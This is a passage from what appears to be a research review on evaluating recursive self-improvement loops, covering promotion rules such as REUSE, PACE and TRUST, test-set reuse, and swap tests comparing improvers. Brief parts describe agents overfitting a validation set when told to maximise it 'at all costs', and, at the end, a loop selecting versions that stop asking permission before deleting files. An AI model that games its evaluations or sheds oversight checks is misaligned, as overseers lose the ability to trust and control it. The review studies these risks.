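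Fresh tasks would prevent this, but labelled tasks are often expensive and a loop may run for hundreds of rounds.

### How REUSE accounts for a reused test set

Sun and colleagues designed a promotion rule called REUSE that uses one test set for the whole run. The loop draws this set of $n$ tasks before the run begins, and the improver has separate development data that it can use freely. Each round has four steps.

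1. The improver proposes up to $K$ candidates.
2. The loop runs each candidate on the same test tasks as the current version and counts only the tasks where one succeeds and the other fails.
3. A sign test compares the candidate's wins with its losses. If the two versions were equally good, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin.
4. If at least one candidate passes the required threshold, the loop promotes the passing candidate with the largest measured gain. The improver learns which candidate won, or that none did, and sees no test scores.

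For example, suppose two versions get different results on 200 of 2,000 tasks, and the candidate wins 115 and loses 85. Its measured gain is 1.5 points. If the versions were equally good, the candidate would win at least 115 of the 200 about 2% of the time. This result would pass a single test at the usual 5% level, but REUSE sets a much stricter threshold because the improver can still learn something from accept-or-reject decisions.

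REUSE sets the threshold by counting everything the improver could have learned. With eight candidates per round, each round has nine possible outcomes, so by round 3 the improver has seen one of 81 possible histories. Once the improver's development data and random choices are fixed, each history determines which candidates it will propose next. In principle, someone could therefore list all 81 sets of candidates before looking at the test set. Every comparison on that list is an ordinary valid test, and the list must include the comparisons the loop actually makes, so correcting for the whole list is enough.

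If there have been $p$ promotions before round $t$, they could have occurred in $\binom{t-1}{p}$ combinations of rounds, with $K$ possible winners each time. Each candidate then gets the error budget

$$\delta_{t,p}=\frac{\alpha}{\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}\cdot\frac{1}{t(t+1)}\cdot\frac{1}{(p+1)(p+2)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the maximum allowed chance of any false promotion in the run. The last two fractions divide it among rounds and numbers of promotions so that the total never exceeds $\alpha$, however long the loop runs. REUSE assigns half of each share to the sign test and half to a lower bound on the size of the gain. With $\alpha=0.05$ and eight candidates, the sign test in round 1 has a threshold of about 0.0008, so the candidate with 115 wins fails.

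The resulting theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every promotion in the run raises true performance. It rests on two assumptions:

- The test tasks are a random sample of the intended tasks, drawn independently of the starting system, the development data and the improver's random choices.
- The test set influences the improver only through promotion decisions.

A model that saw the benchmark during its original training could violate the first assumption. A log file containing test scores would violate the second, and so would an engineer who watches those scores and adjusts the improver's instructions. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the loop will find any improvements.

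### The smallest gain a test set can detect

Strict thresholds cause the loop to miss small improvements. If a candidate and the current version disagree on a share $d$ of tasks, Sun and colleagues show that the smallest true gain REUSE can reliably detect is approximately

$$\Delta_{\min}=\sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}}$$

With $\alpha=0.05$, eight candidates and 10% disagreement, this gives:

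| Size of test set | Round 1 | Round 100, after five promotions |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tasks | 2.7 points | 6.9 points |
| 10,000 tasks | 1.2 points | 3.1 points |

By round 100, there are about 2.3 trillion possible histories with five promotions. The threshold rises much more slowly than that number because it depends on the logarithm of the error budget. Still, a loop usually finds its large improvements early, so this rule becomes stricter as the remaining gains get smaller.

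Some of this strictness is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues constructed an improver that receives only promotion decisions and combines lucky changes, much like the one with 50 harmless changes above. They used it to prove that, for a broad class of threshold rules, the required evidence must grow at a comparable rate as promotions accumulate. Otherwise, an improver of this kind will almost certainly get a false promotion. The class does not include every rule for pass/fail tasks, so a more lenient safe rule may exist.

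An operator can lower the threshold by sending fewer candidates to the test set. If the improver uses development data to choose one candidate for each test, $K$ falls to 1. At the fourth such test, after three promotions, a set of 2,000 tasks can detect a gain of 3.1 points.

### REUSE in practice

Sun and colleagues compared promotion rules in the forest-cover experiment described earlier, in which a small Qwen model proposed changes to a classifier. They ran each rule 30 times at each test set size, with 200 rounds per run. They counted a promotion as false if it brought no improvement on 50,000 separate examples.

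| Promotion rule | Final gain, 2,000 test examples | False promotions in 30 runs | Final gain, 10,000 test examples | False promotions in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 7.04 points | 75 | 7.19 points | 71 |
| Highest score wins, drafts from four best versions | 6.72 | 89 | 6.85 | 59 |
| Highest score wins, parents chosen as in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 3.89 | 34 | 4.03 | 18 |
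| Paired test, 5% error for each candidate | 6.45 | 4 | 7.23 | 3 |
| Paired test, 5% divided by 1,600 | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 | 0 |

False promotions did little damage to the final result here. With the smaller test set, promoting whichever candidate scored highest led to 75 false promotions out of 390, yet the final classifiers were as good as those from REUSE. Better changes later in the run made up for the bad ones. REUSE gave more confidence in each promotion, and its scores overstated the final gain by 0.05 points, compared with 0.43 when promoting the highest scorer.

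The comparison is less favourable to REUSE than the table suggests, because its improver also searched differently. It first developed drafts on the 20,000 development examples and sent only promising ones to the test set. In a later check with ten runs, it used the test set about four times per run. When the researchers had it use the test set in every round, REUSE still made no false promotions, but the number of promotions per run fell from 3.2 to 1.0 with 2,000 examples, and from 5.9 to 3.3 with 10,000. REUSE's good final results therefore came partly from screening drafts first, which could help other rules too.

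The true gains were also estimates. If two versions disagree on 10% of examples, the difference measured on 50,000 examples has a standard error of 0.14 points. Some slightly helpful changes may therefore have been counted as false, and some slightly harmful ones as real. This is unlikely to affect the result for REUSE, because its smallest promoted gain was 1.20 points with the smaller test set and 0.34 with the larger one. These results come from a single tabular dataset, and a coding agent might behave differently.

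REUSE's lower bounds on progress were much less informative than its promotion decisions. In the ten-run check, the true gain averaged about 6.4 points, but the rule could certify only 0.7 points.

### Testing one candidate at a time

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a simpler rule, based on a betting game, that limits the error for each candidate separately. The loop starts with one unit of imaginary money and runs the candidate and the current version on the same tasks. Whenever the two disagree, it bets half its money that the candidate was right. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The loop promotes the candidate if the money ever reaches 20 units, which takes eight wins in a row or a longer series with some losses.

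If the candidate is no better than the current version, the bets are at best fair, so the money does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 units to 5%. The loop can therefore check after every task and stop as soon as the money reaches 20 units, whereas stopping early in an ordinary significance test would raise its error rate.

In ZayxShawn's experiments, small Qwen2.5 models tried to improve their own prompts using the same 40 tasks repeatedly, and the results were measured on 120 separate tasks. In one version, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction that the model could remove. Accepting every change that raised the score led to about three accepted changes per run, of which 30% to 42% were false. PACE accepted the removal of the harmful instruction in all five runs per model and accepted no other changes.

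In another version of the experiment, no large improvement was available and the models answered with some randomness. Accepting every change that raised the score led to 13 to 21 changes per run, at least 72% of them false improvements, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE and a paired test with a fixed number of tasks each made fewer than one change per run. The paired test also matched PACE's accuracy in the experiment with the harmful instruction. Much of PACE's benefit may therefore come from comparing versions on the same tasks and requiring clear evidence of improvement.

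PACE can miss small useful changes. If it always bets half the money, the money tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements. When 10% of tasks produce a disagreement, that requires a gain of about 2.6 points, and adding more tasks does not lower this threshold. Smaller bets lower it, but PACE then takes longer to accept large gains. When ZayxShawn used a milder harmful instruction, removing it was worth 18 points, and PACE gained 14 on average.

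The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so a run that tests 100 worthless candidates may promote up to five of them on average. ZayxShawn also leaves the effect of reusing the test set to be measured by experiment, so the formal guarantee does not cover an improver that has adapted to the test set.

### A limit for the whole run

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a guarantee that covers the whole run. The method uses statistical evidence instead of the formal proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required. The improver can use any search method, but each candidate it selects must pass a confirmation test on data that is still valid for that candidate. The $k$th test gets a share of the total error budget $\alpha$, such as $\alpha/[k(k+1)]$. The shares sum to at most $\alpha$, so the chance of any false promotion in the run is also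 at most $\alpha$.

This budget is much larger than REUSE's in later rounds because the method assumes valid confirmation data instead of counting what the improver could have learned from old results. Even so, the threshold soon becomes hard to meet. With $\alpha=0.05$, the tenth confirmation has an error budget of 0.00045. In one of Wu and colleagues' calculations, a candidate wins 55% of its comparisons and the test can use up to 512. The test accepts this candidate 29% of the time with an error budget of 0.05, but 4.6% of the time with the tenth confirmation's budget. No test with that budget and that many comparisons could accept it more than 14.6% of the time.

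Wu and colleagues tested the method by using it to choose settings for a program that calculates integrals, where they could work out the true quality of every setting. Across 2,000 runs, accepting any candidate that did better on eight tasks produced at least one false promotion in 76.5% of runs. Their method produced none and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but used almost nine times as many evaluations. Using a separate 5% test for each candidate also produced no false promotions, with slightly fewer evaluations.

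In a second set of simulations, between 3.4% and 4% of runs had a false promotion with separate 5% tests, compared with at most 0.2% under the stricter rule, which sets a budget for the whole run. Almost all the extra false promotions were changes that had no effect, and both rules promoted harmful changes extremely rarely. The stricter rule also accepted fewer useful changes, so its final systems were worse in all four settings.

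The researchers also ran a short demonstration on an image classifier. In 25,000 random comparisons, the first candidate was right and its parent wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse happened 954 times, so the loop promoted the candidate. The next candidate had gained 0.4 points on the development set, but it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the loop kept the existing version. Two attempts are too few to show how often the method makes mistakes, but the second is an example of a small development gain that disappears on confirmation.

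If the strength of evidence from any single test is limited, a fixed lifetime error budget allows only a finite number of promotions on average. A loop meant to continue indefinitely therefore has to gather stronger evidence as it goes or find a justified way to share evidence between tests.

### Tolerating a share of bad promotions

The previous rule counts a loop with 50 good promotions and one bad one as a failure, although many operators would be pleased with that result. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) instead limits the expected share of promotions that are bad. Its rule, TRUST, starts with an error budget and loosens the threshold as promotions accumulate, because one mistake is a smaller share of ten promotions than of two. A language model can direct more of the budget to promising candidates, and the guarantee holds even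 if the model chooses badly.

The researchers tested the rules on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, each with two models, for a total of six settings. They ran each loop five times per setting, with 30 rounds per run and 200 validation examples. They measured the true gains on another 300 examples. The table shows averages over the settings.

| Rule | Final gain | Share of promotions that brought no improvement |
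|---|---|---|
| Promote every higher score | 23.6 points | 45.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0 | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% |

With only 200 examples, the Statistical Gödel Machine's limits on error for the whole run prevented nearly all progress. One version made three promotions across all its runs, and the other made none.

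TRUST did well partly because its formal guarantee is loose. In these experiments, the guarantee allowed up to 30% of promotions to lower true performance by 10 points or more. The measured results were much better, but the theorem does not guarantee them. The guarantee also depends on an upper limit on how much reusing examples inflates scores, and Gao, Qi and Cui have no method for estimating that limit from data. TRUST's lead over promoting every candidate with a higher score was about one point, in a comparison with five runs per setting.

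Tolerating small losses also risks letting them add up. Five changes that each lower the score by two points would all be within TRUST's tolerance, but together they could lower it by ten. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on updates to medical software, where researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep." Comparing each candidate with the original system as well as the current one would reveal the decline.

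### How much reused benchmarks mislead in practice

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout, a test set that analysts query through a program called Thresholdout. When an analyst asks for a model's accuracy, the program calculates it on both the training data and the holdout. If the two figures are close, it returns the training figure, which reveals very little about the holdout. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added. The answers remain accurate even if the analyst uses them to choose the next query, up to a limit set by the size of the holdout. They give the improver more information than accept-or-reject decisions would, but they are estimates, and someone still has to decide which differences justify accepting a change.

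These methods protect against the worst case, but reusing a test set in ordinary research seems to do much less damage. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) summarises two large studies from 2019. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy was lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old ones mostly carried over. Roelofs and colleagues examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants could repeatedly check their scores on a public leaderboard. They compared these scores with the final results and found little sign of serious overfitting.

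Bertran and colleagues then tested AI research agents directly. On eight datasets, a Claude model trained other models and repeatedly checked them against a validation set, sometimes over hundreds of attempts. The trained models' results on a separate holdout set closely followed their validation results.

They suspected that successful strategies can usually be described in a few words, which leaves little room for the quirks of a particular validation set. To test this, they had a second agent compress each strategy into at most 32 tokens (short pieces of text). A fresh agent then received the description and the training data, but no validation data, and matched the original result to within 5% in 38 of 41 cases. In another experiment, the first agent learned only whether each model beat the best so far. On every dataset, it did at least as well as with full scores. Withholding scores,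 as REUSE does, may therefore reduce performance very little.

The researchers could also make the agents overfit by telling them to maximise validation performance "at all costs" and giving them access to the individual validation examples. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was then more than 10% better than the holdout result. Attempts to reproduce the results from short descriptions failed for all 38 of these cases and for six of the other 64. Asking a fresh agent to reproduce a gain from a short description is therefore a useful check when no untouched test set is left.

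This evidence is compatible with the high rates of false promotion in self-improvement experiments. Bertran and colleagues used validation sets of at least 5,000 examples and tested whether the overall result held up. The experiments by ZayxShawn and by Gao, Qi and Cui used 40 and 200 examples and judged every promotion separately. Both patterns appeared in Sun and colleagues' experiment, which used 2,000 examples and no statistical protection. It overstated the total gain by less than half a point, but about a fifth of the individual promotions were false.

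### Choosing a rule

No acceptance rule can detect small gains with a small test set. If a loop has 40 tasks and two versions get different results on 10% of them, only four tasks separate the versions. Even if the candidate wins all four, chance alone would produce that result 1 time in 16, so no exact paired test at the 5% level can accept it. With 200 tasks and 20 differing results, the candidate has to win 15, a measured gain of 5 points. In the first round of REUSE with eight candidates, it would have to win 18, a gain of 8 points. An operator who expects improvements of one point needs thousands of tasks, or has to test several changes together without learning which ones helped.

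Which kind of error to limit depends on how much harm a mistake would do. For prompts or tools that people can easily restore, a paired test for each candidate and a sealed audit of the final version are usually enough. A useless change adds some clutter and uses some computing time, and a run-level guarantee would mostly prevent changes of that kind. If the loop makes many promotions and can tolerate a few bad ones, it is better to limit the share of promotions that are bad, as long as the tolerated loss is much smaller than the 10 points in the TRUST experiments. A limit for the whole run makes sense when one bad promotion would do serious harm or be hard to undo, for example if each accepted version goes straight to customers. This limit needs a large test set and will probably lead the operator to reject many real improvements.

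The test must also match what the loop accepts. Wu and colleagues distinguish a trained model from the procedure that trained it. Thousands of test examples can show that one trained model is better than another, but the better model may have come from a lucky training run rather than a better procedure. If the loop will reuse the procedure, it needs evidence from several training runs, each of which counts as roughly one observation.

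When new tasks are available, the operator can use a fresh set each round or add them to one large reused set. Suppose a loop has 200,000 tasks for 100 rounds, with eight candidates per round and 10% disagreement. With a fresh set of 2,000 tasks each round and a permitted error rate of 5% divided by the 800 tests, it can detect a gain of about 3.2 points in any round. If it instead tests every candidate on all 200,000 tasks and accounts for reuse as REUSE does, it can detect a gain of 0.7 points in the last round after five promotions, but this takes 100 times as many task runs. Reuse is better when tasks are scarce and cheap to run, and fresh sets are better when running the system is the main expense.

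## Testing whether the improvement process itself gets better

Liu and colleagues point out that a fixed update strategy can keep producing better agents. The claim that the improver itself got better therefore needs its own evidence.

### Five claims and the evidence for each

Chen and colleagues, who examined 90 self-improvement studies, separate five claims that such studies make:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Weaker evidence that people often offer |
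|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | First and last versions compared on tasks unused for selection, with an independent grader | A higher development score, or a count of accepted changes |
| Gains accumulate | Audit scores from several rounds on one fixed set of tasks | Development scores for each round, or a single audit at the end |
| Gains recur | Two or more audited reruns of the whole loop from the same start | Repeated tests of one final system |
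| The improver is better | Earlier and later improvers applied to the same starting system with the same budget | A better final system, or the mere ability to edit the improver |
| Improver gains grow | Several such comparisons over a stated number of rounds, with total costs | A few rounds of accelerating scores |

These claims are largely independent. Every rerun of a loop can end in a gain even if some rounds bring no improvement, and a later improver can be better than an earlier one even in a run whose scores have stalled. A loop whose improver never changes can still reliably produce better systems and accumulate gains, and many useful loops work this way.

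Chen and colleagues collected some results that show why each claim needs its own test. A loop called the Mendel Gödel Machine raised a coding agent's accuracy from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks that guided the search, but by only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other benchmarks. A system called DataFoundry performed best after two rounds, and a third round lowered its score on finance tasks from 66.1 to 58.3. MedForge-RSI, a medical study, fixed its configurations in advance and found that the best result from a single run often failed to recur with new random seeds.

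### Why one run cannot show a better improver

Gain per round is not enough to compare an early version of an improver with a later one, because the two versions worked on different systems and some systems are easier to improve than others. If the early version gained 0.1 and the later version gained 0.8, the later one may not be eight times as good, since its system may have been easier to improve.

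Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver gains 0.1 on average from A and 0.8 from B. System B might know most of the answers but print them in the wrong format, for instance, while A does not know them. Suppose that the loop reaches A early and B later:

| Starting system | Gain with the earlier improver | Gain with the later improver |
|---|---|---|
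| A | 0.1 (observed) | 0.1 (never observed) |
| B | 0.8 (never observed) | 0.8 (observed) |

The observed gains differ by 0.7, although the two improvers are equally good. The run would produce the same observed gains if the starting system made no difference and the later improver really were better, with a gain of 0.8 whether it started from A or B.

Let $g(s,I)$ be the expected audited gain when improver $I$ works on system $s$ with a fixed budget. A run reveals $g(S_t,I_t)$, the gain for the system and improver paired in round $t$. Chen and colleagues proved that if each system always comes with the same improver, rerunning the loop any number of times cannot show whether the improver matters. In real loops, chance may pair the same system with different improvers in different runs, but a loop that edits its improver only through its own retained changes comes close to a fixed pairing.

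A test can also miss real progress in the improver, because a system's gains have to shrink as it approaches a perfect score.

### The swap test

A swap test fills in the missing cells of the table. The researchers save an earlier and a later improver, give each one a copy of the same starting system and the same budget, and audit the systems that result. They then estimate

$$g(s,I_{\text{later}})-g(s,I_{\text{earlier}})$$

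In the example, this difference is zero whether the test starts from A or from B. The copies must be identical, since two systems with equal scores can differ greatly in how easy they are to improve. A later improver may be better at repairing weak systems but no better at refining strong ones, so a general claim requires tests on several starting systems chosen in advance.

The test can still be run when the same code does the tasks and makes the changes, as in many coding agents. The earlier and later agents each run from their own code and edit separate copies of the earlier agent's code.

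Many studies instead compare a loop whose improver can change with one whose improver stays frozen. This is the right comparison for an operator deciding whether to let a system edit its improver, because it measures the effect of that permission over a whole run. It doesn't show that the later improver is better than the earlier one, because an early edit might by luck have produced a system that even the original improver could have improved a lot. The comparison can also hide a better improver if the loop used so much of its budget revising the improver that little was left to run it.

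An agent's performance on ordinary tasks is also an unreliable measure of its ability to improve itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* assumes that a better coder is also better at modifying itself, but Chen and colleagues cite work on the related Huxley-Gödel Machine in which an agent's benchmark score could diverge from its descendants' performance. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore guides its search by the combined performance of an agent's whole line of descendants, which *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) calls clade-level metaproductivity.

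### How often researchers run these tests

Chen and colleagues searched arXiv for papers submitted up to 17 October 2026 with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. Of the 173 papers they found, 114 ran and evaluated a loop that retained changes, and 90 of those called their own system recursively self-improving. A language model read each paper in full, proposed codes for what the paper reported, and gave the supporting passages.

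To check the model, a person coded a random sample of 30 papers without seeing the model's answers. The researchers used the disagreements to clarify the coding rules and recoded all the papers on the affected items. A third reader then settled the 177 disagreements without knowing which answers came from the model, and sided with the person on 174 of them. The model's first answers had been wrong on about a fifth of the items. Nobody checked most of the individual codes outside the sample.

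In the 22 of the 90 studies that the human-coded figures cover, 45% evaluated on tasks not used for selection and 14% had two or more audited reruns. These figures are more trustworthy as readings of the papers than the full census's 60% and 22%, but they are less precise, with 95% intervals of roughly 27% to 65% and 5% to 33%. Of the 45 studies that claimed accumulating gains, 27 audited more than one round.

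For the claim of a better improver, Chen and colleagues had a separate coder examine every relevant comparison without seeing their codes. The two codings agreed on the type of comparison in 81% of cases, and the researchers adopted the new codes, with a stricter rule for what counts as the same start. Among the 26 studies that made the claim:

| Comparison reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Swap test with matched budgets | 4 |
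| Swap test without a stated matched budget | 3 |
| Changing improver against a frozen one | 7 |
| Some other comparison, such as a different method | 9 |
| None | 3 |

The proposed method did better in 22 of the 23 comparisons, but researchers may have been less likely to report comparisons that went badly. The census covers only papers that use the label, so it provides little evidence about self-improvement research under other names.

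One of the four matched swap tests was for MASS, the system whose gains disappeared on benchmarks with tests a computer could run. An improvement found in a swap test is only as reliable as the audit used to measure it.

### What swap tests have found

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) describes a system that suits the test well, because its improver is a separate program. The program takes a scoring function $u$, a solution $s$ and a language model $L$, and returns a solution that should score higher. The first version simply asks the model for several candidates and keeps the best. Since the improver is itself a program, it can also work on its own code. STOP scores an improver by how good its solutions are on a set $D$ of other tasks:

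$$\hat u(I)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D}\mathbb{E}\big[u\big(I(u,s,L)\big)\big],\qquad I_t=I_{t-1}(\hat u,\,I_{t-1},\,L)$$

In the equation on the right, each improver produces its successor by trying to raise $\hat u$. Chen and colleagues report that the researchers tested successive improvers on the same held-out tasks from the same initial solutions. The rewritten improver did better than the original with GPT-4, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. A model may therefore have to be capable enough before it can usefully rewrite its own improver.

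#### A later improver with a larger gain

The clearest positive result under a matched budget comes from Tan and colleagues' MetaRSI system. It improves a model by changing its training data, weights and harness (the code, instructions and tools around the model). A scheduler decides the order of these changes and can rewrite the methods that propose them. Another part of the system revises the scheduler after each term, which is one use of the full improvement budget. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters did all of this for itself.

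After the first term, Tan and colleagues made two copies of the improved system. The original improver worked on one copy and the revised improver on the other, with equal budgets and the same sealed test tasks. Over five runs, the revised improver raised the average score on four benchmarks by a mean of 7.2 points, and the original by 4.9. The revised improver's advantage ranged from 1.6 points on Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks in a computer's command line, to 3.3 points on AIME, a mathematics competition. The AIME set contained 60 problems, so 3.3 points is at most two problems.

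Both branches then continued to the fifth term:

| | Original improver | Improver revised after each term |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in term 2 | 4.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Gain in term 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Total gain after five terms | 20.7 | 26.2 |

Tan and colleagues describe this as compounding because the gap between the totals grew in every term. But only term 2 was a swap test. By term 5, the two improvers were working on different systems, and the system in the right-hand column already scored higher and probably had less left to gain. The difference in gain per term fell from 2.3 points to 0.7, but neither this fall nor the growing gap in totals shows whether the improver's advantage shrank or grew. A test of compounding would repeat the swap at term 5, with both improvers starting from the same system.

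Revising the improver also uses resources, which Tan and colleagues measured separately from the matched budget. The branch with revisions took 2.5 terms to gain 20 points, while the branch without them took 4. The revisions therefore saved resources only if together they used less than 1.5 terms' worth.

#### An improver that helps in a new field

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the Darwin Gödel Machine so that it could edit more of its own improvement process. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies both the task agent and itself. People still set fixed rules for evaluating agents and for choosing which ones to modify next.

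Over 100 rounds, the hyperagents reached a median score of 0.710 at predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers. With the meta agent frozen, the median was 0.0. That gap is less impressive than it looks, because the original agent failed at this task by giving its answers in the wrong format. On designing rewards for a simulated robot, the score was 0.372 with an editable meta agent and 0.213 with a frozen one. On coding, the editable meta agent brought no visible advantage. The hyperagents improved from 0.140 to 0.340 on the training tasks, while the earlier Darwin Gödel Machine had improved from 0.140 to 0.380.

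The researchers then moved the evolved hyperagents to a new field, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Chen and colleagues did not count this as a swap test, because the evolved task agent moved along with the evolved meta agent. A version of *Hyperagents* dated 3 November 2026, after the census closed, separates the two parts. Each setting had five runs of 50 rounds, with the meta agent held fixed during the run:

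| Task agent at the start | Meta agent | Median gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Evolved | Original | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Original | Evolved | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

The two rows that start with the original task agent form a swap test, in which the evolved meta agent did far better. It had never worked on this task, so it must have learned something general. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to features the system had written for itself, such as a record of which changes had helped and a memory of diagnoses and plans.

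It is unclear how much better the evolved improver would be with a stronger starting agent. The original task agent scored zero here too because of its output format, so part of the gain may come from fixing that format. Both improvers had 50 rounds, but a round with a more elaborate improver may use more compute. In a longer experiment, with 200 rounds and meta agents free to change, runs that started from evolved hyperagents reached 0.640 and runs that started from the original reached 0.610. The difference was not statistically significant, so the evolved improver may mainly have saved time.

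### Loops without a conclusive test

Robeyns and colleagues' self-improving coding agent (SICA) went from 17% to 53% on 50 software problems. It also wrote an editing tool that later versions could use on their own code, which could plausibly have made them better improvers. But the researchers ran no control in which the original agent remained the improver throughout. The original agent might have found the same tools on its own, so the higher score is evidence that the agent got better at solving those problems but doesn't show whether it got better at making improvements.

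A swap test would give the original agent and the round-14 agent identical copies of the original code, let each make five rounds of changes, and test the results on new problems. The published run cost about $7,000 for 15 rounds. At that rate, running this test five times would cost roughly $23,000.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tested whether the improvement process itself gets better, but the result was inconclusive. Their system, AIDE², rewrites the code of an agent that carries out AI research tasks such as training models. In an eight-day run, it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that people had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent also matched or beat the human-designed one on four benchmarks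 not used in selection.

In all these runs, however, the human-designed agent was the improver, and the accepted rewrites changed only the agent being edited. To test whether a discovered agent could take over as the improver, Srikanth and colleagues gave both agents the same system to improve, with three runs of 50 rounds each. The average final grades were 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the human-designed one. The discovered agent seemed to reach that level faster, after about 20 rounds instead of 40, but the runs varied too much for the researchers to draw a conclusion.

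Three runs can reveal only a very large difference. If the final scores of separate runs have standard deviation $\sigma$, then detecting a true difference of $\delta$ with 80% probability, in a test at the 5% level, takes roughly

$$n\approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs for each improver. With three runs, the difference must be more than twice the standard deviation. If runs vary by 2 points, detecting an advantage of 2.3 points, as large as MetaRSI's, takes about 12 runs per improver. The number can be smaller if the runs come in pairs that share a starting system and much of the same variation. AIDE² also compared the two agents on the grade that guided its search, so even a clear difference would have needed confirmation on other tasks.

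### Simple search with the same budget

A loop takes a lot of computing time, and almost any use of extra computing time can raise a score. To credit the gain to self-improvement, researchers need to know what score the same resources would have produced without it. Only 33 of the 90 studies in the census compared their loop with an alternative at a matched budget.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, made this comparison for loops that rewrite an agent's harness. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, giving each method five attempts per task. Parallel sampling made the attempts independently and chose one. Sequential refinement let the model revise its previous attempt. Harness evolution used the attempts to improve a harness shared by all the tasks. The table gives the average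 over the models, with two runs per model.

| Method | No tests available, final answer correct | Tests available, at least one attempt correct |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |

The best of five attempts using harness evolution with tests scored 11 points higher than a single attempt with the original harness, but simply trying again brought a larger gain. A typical attempt with the evolved harness reached 69.7% accuracy, only 2 points above the original.

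Evolving a harness could still be worthwhile if the harness helped on later tasks, since sampling needs extra attempts on every task. Wang and colleagues tested this by evolving a harness on 45 tasks, choosing the best version on 10 others and running it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% with both the original and the evolved harness.

This result does not extend to every loop. Five rounds is a short search, and AIDE², with 99 proposals, found changes that helped on tasks outside its search. Wang and colleagues also suggest that a better harness can add little on Terminal-Bench because the models already solve most of the tasks with a basic one. Rewriting the harness helped much more on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average score on the 25 public games was 77.5 when the agent could revise its harness during play and 43.3 when it could revise only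 its approach to the game, both with a limit of 2,000 actions. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 38.2 and 21.1. The agent adapted its harness to one game at a time, so these experiments show that such changes can beat simple search, but not that the new harness would help elsewhere.

### A minimum protocol

The reporting standard that Chen and colleagues propose matches the evidence to the claim, so a team that claims only a better product does not have to run a swap test. Pu and colleagues recommend paired continuations from the same system, equal budgets for those continuations, and a separate account of total costs. For a team that claims a better improver, these recommendations lead to a protocol along the following lines:

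1. Before the run, the team states its claim, the tasks it covers and the smallest gain that would matter. It saves the starting system and every improver it may want to compare.
2. The team reruns the whole loop from the same start at least twice, and reports every result and the spread. Two runs show only that a gain can recur. The variation between pilot runs, put into the formula above, gives a better idea of how many runs a swap test needs.
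3. The team fixes the audit rounds in advance, for example rounds 0, 10, 20 and the last, and for each one reports the development score and the score from a sealed audit with an independent grader. The headline result comes from the last round or another round named in advance, since choosing the best audit score would turn the audit into another selection step.
4. In the swap test, an earlier and a later improver work on identical copies of several starting systems, and both stay fixed during the test. A claim that improver gains grow requires further swap tests later in the run.
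5. The team matches budgets in money, tokens or computing time and names the unit. Equal numbers of rounds can be misleading. On two benchmarks, the final AIDE² agent used prompts about 50 times shorter than the original agent's, so the same number of steps could cost very different amounts.
6. At least one comparison spends the loop's search budget on something simpler, such as more attempts with the original system or more rounds with the original improver. If the loop scores many candidates, a run with shuffled feedback shows how much of the gain could be due to chance.
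7. The team reports the full cost, including failed candidates, evaluation, data, revisions to the improver and human work. In the robotics study where the target task never succeeded, people made about two repairs to the agent's harness for every skill change that the loop accepted.

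## Preserving safety from one version to the next

A swap test can show that a later improver produces larger gains, but not how it produces them. A coding agent might finish more tasks because it plans better, or because it no longer asks permission before deleting files. If the score counts only finished tasks, the loop rewards both changes equally.

A self-improvement loop that selects only for capability can lose a safety constraint even if nobody tries to remove it. If the constraint doesn't affect the score, a rewrite can drop it by accident, and selection in later rounds won't favour restoring it. If the constraint slows the system or reduces the number of tasks it completes, as permission checks usually do, versions without it score higher and the loop selects for them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, because the score leaves out part of the goal.

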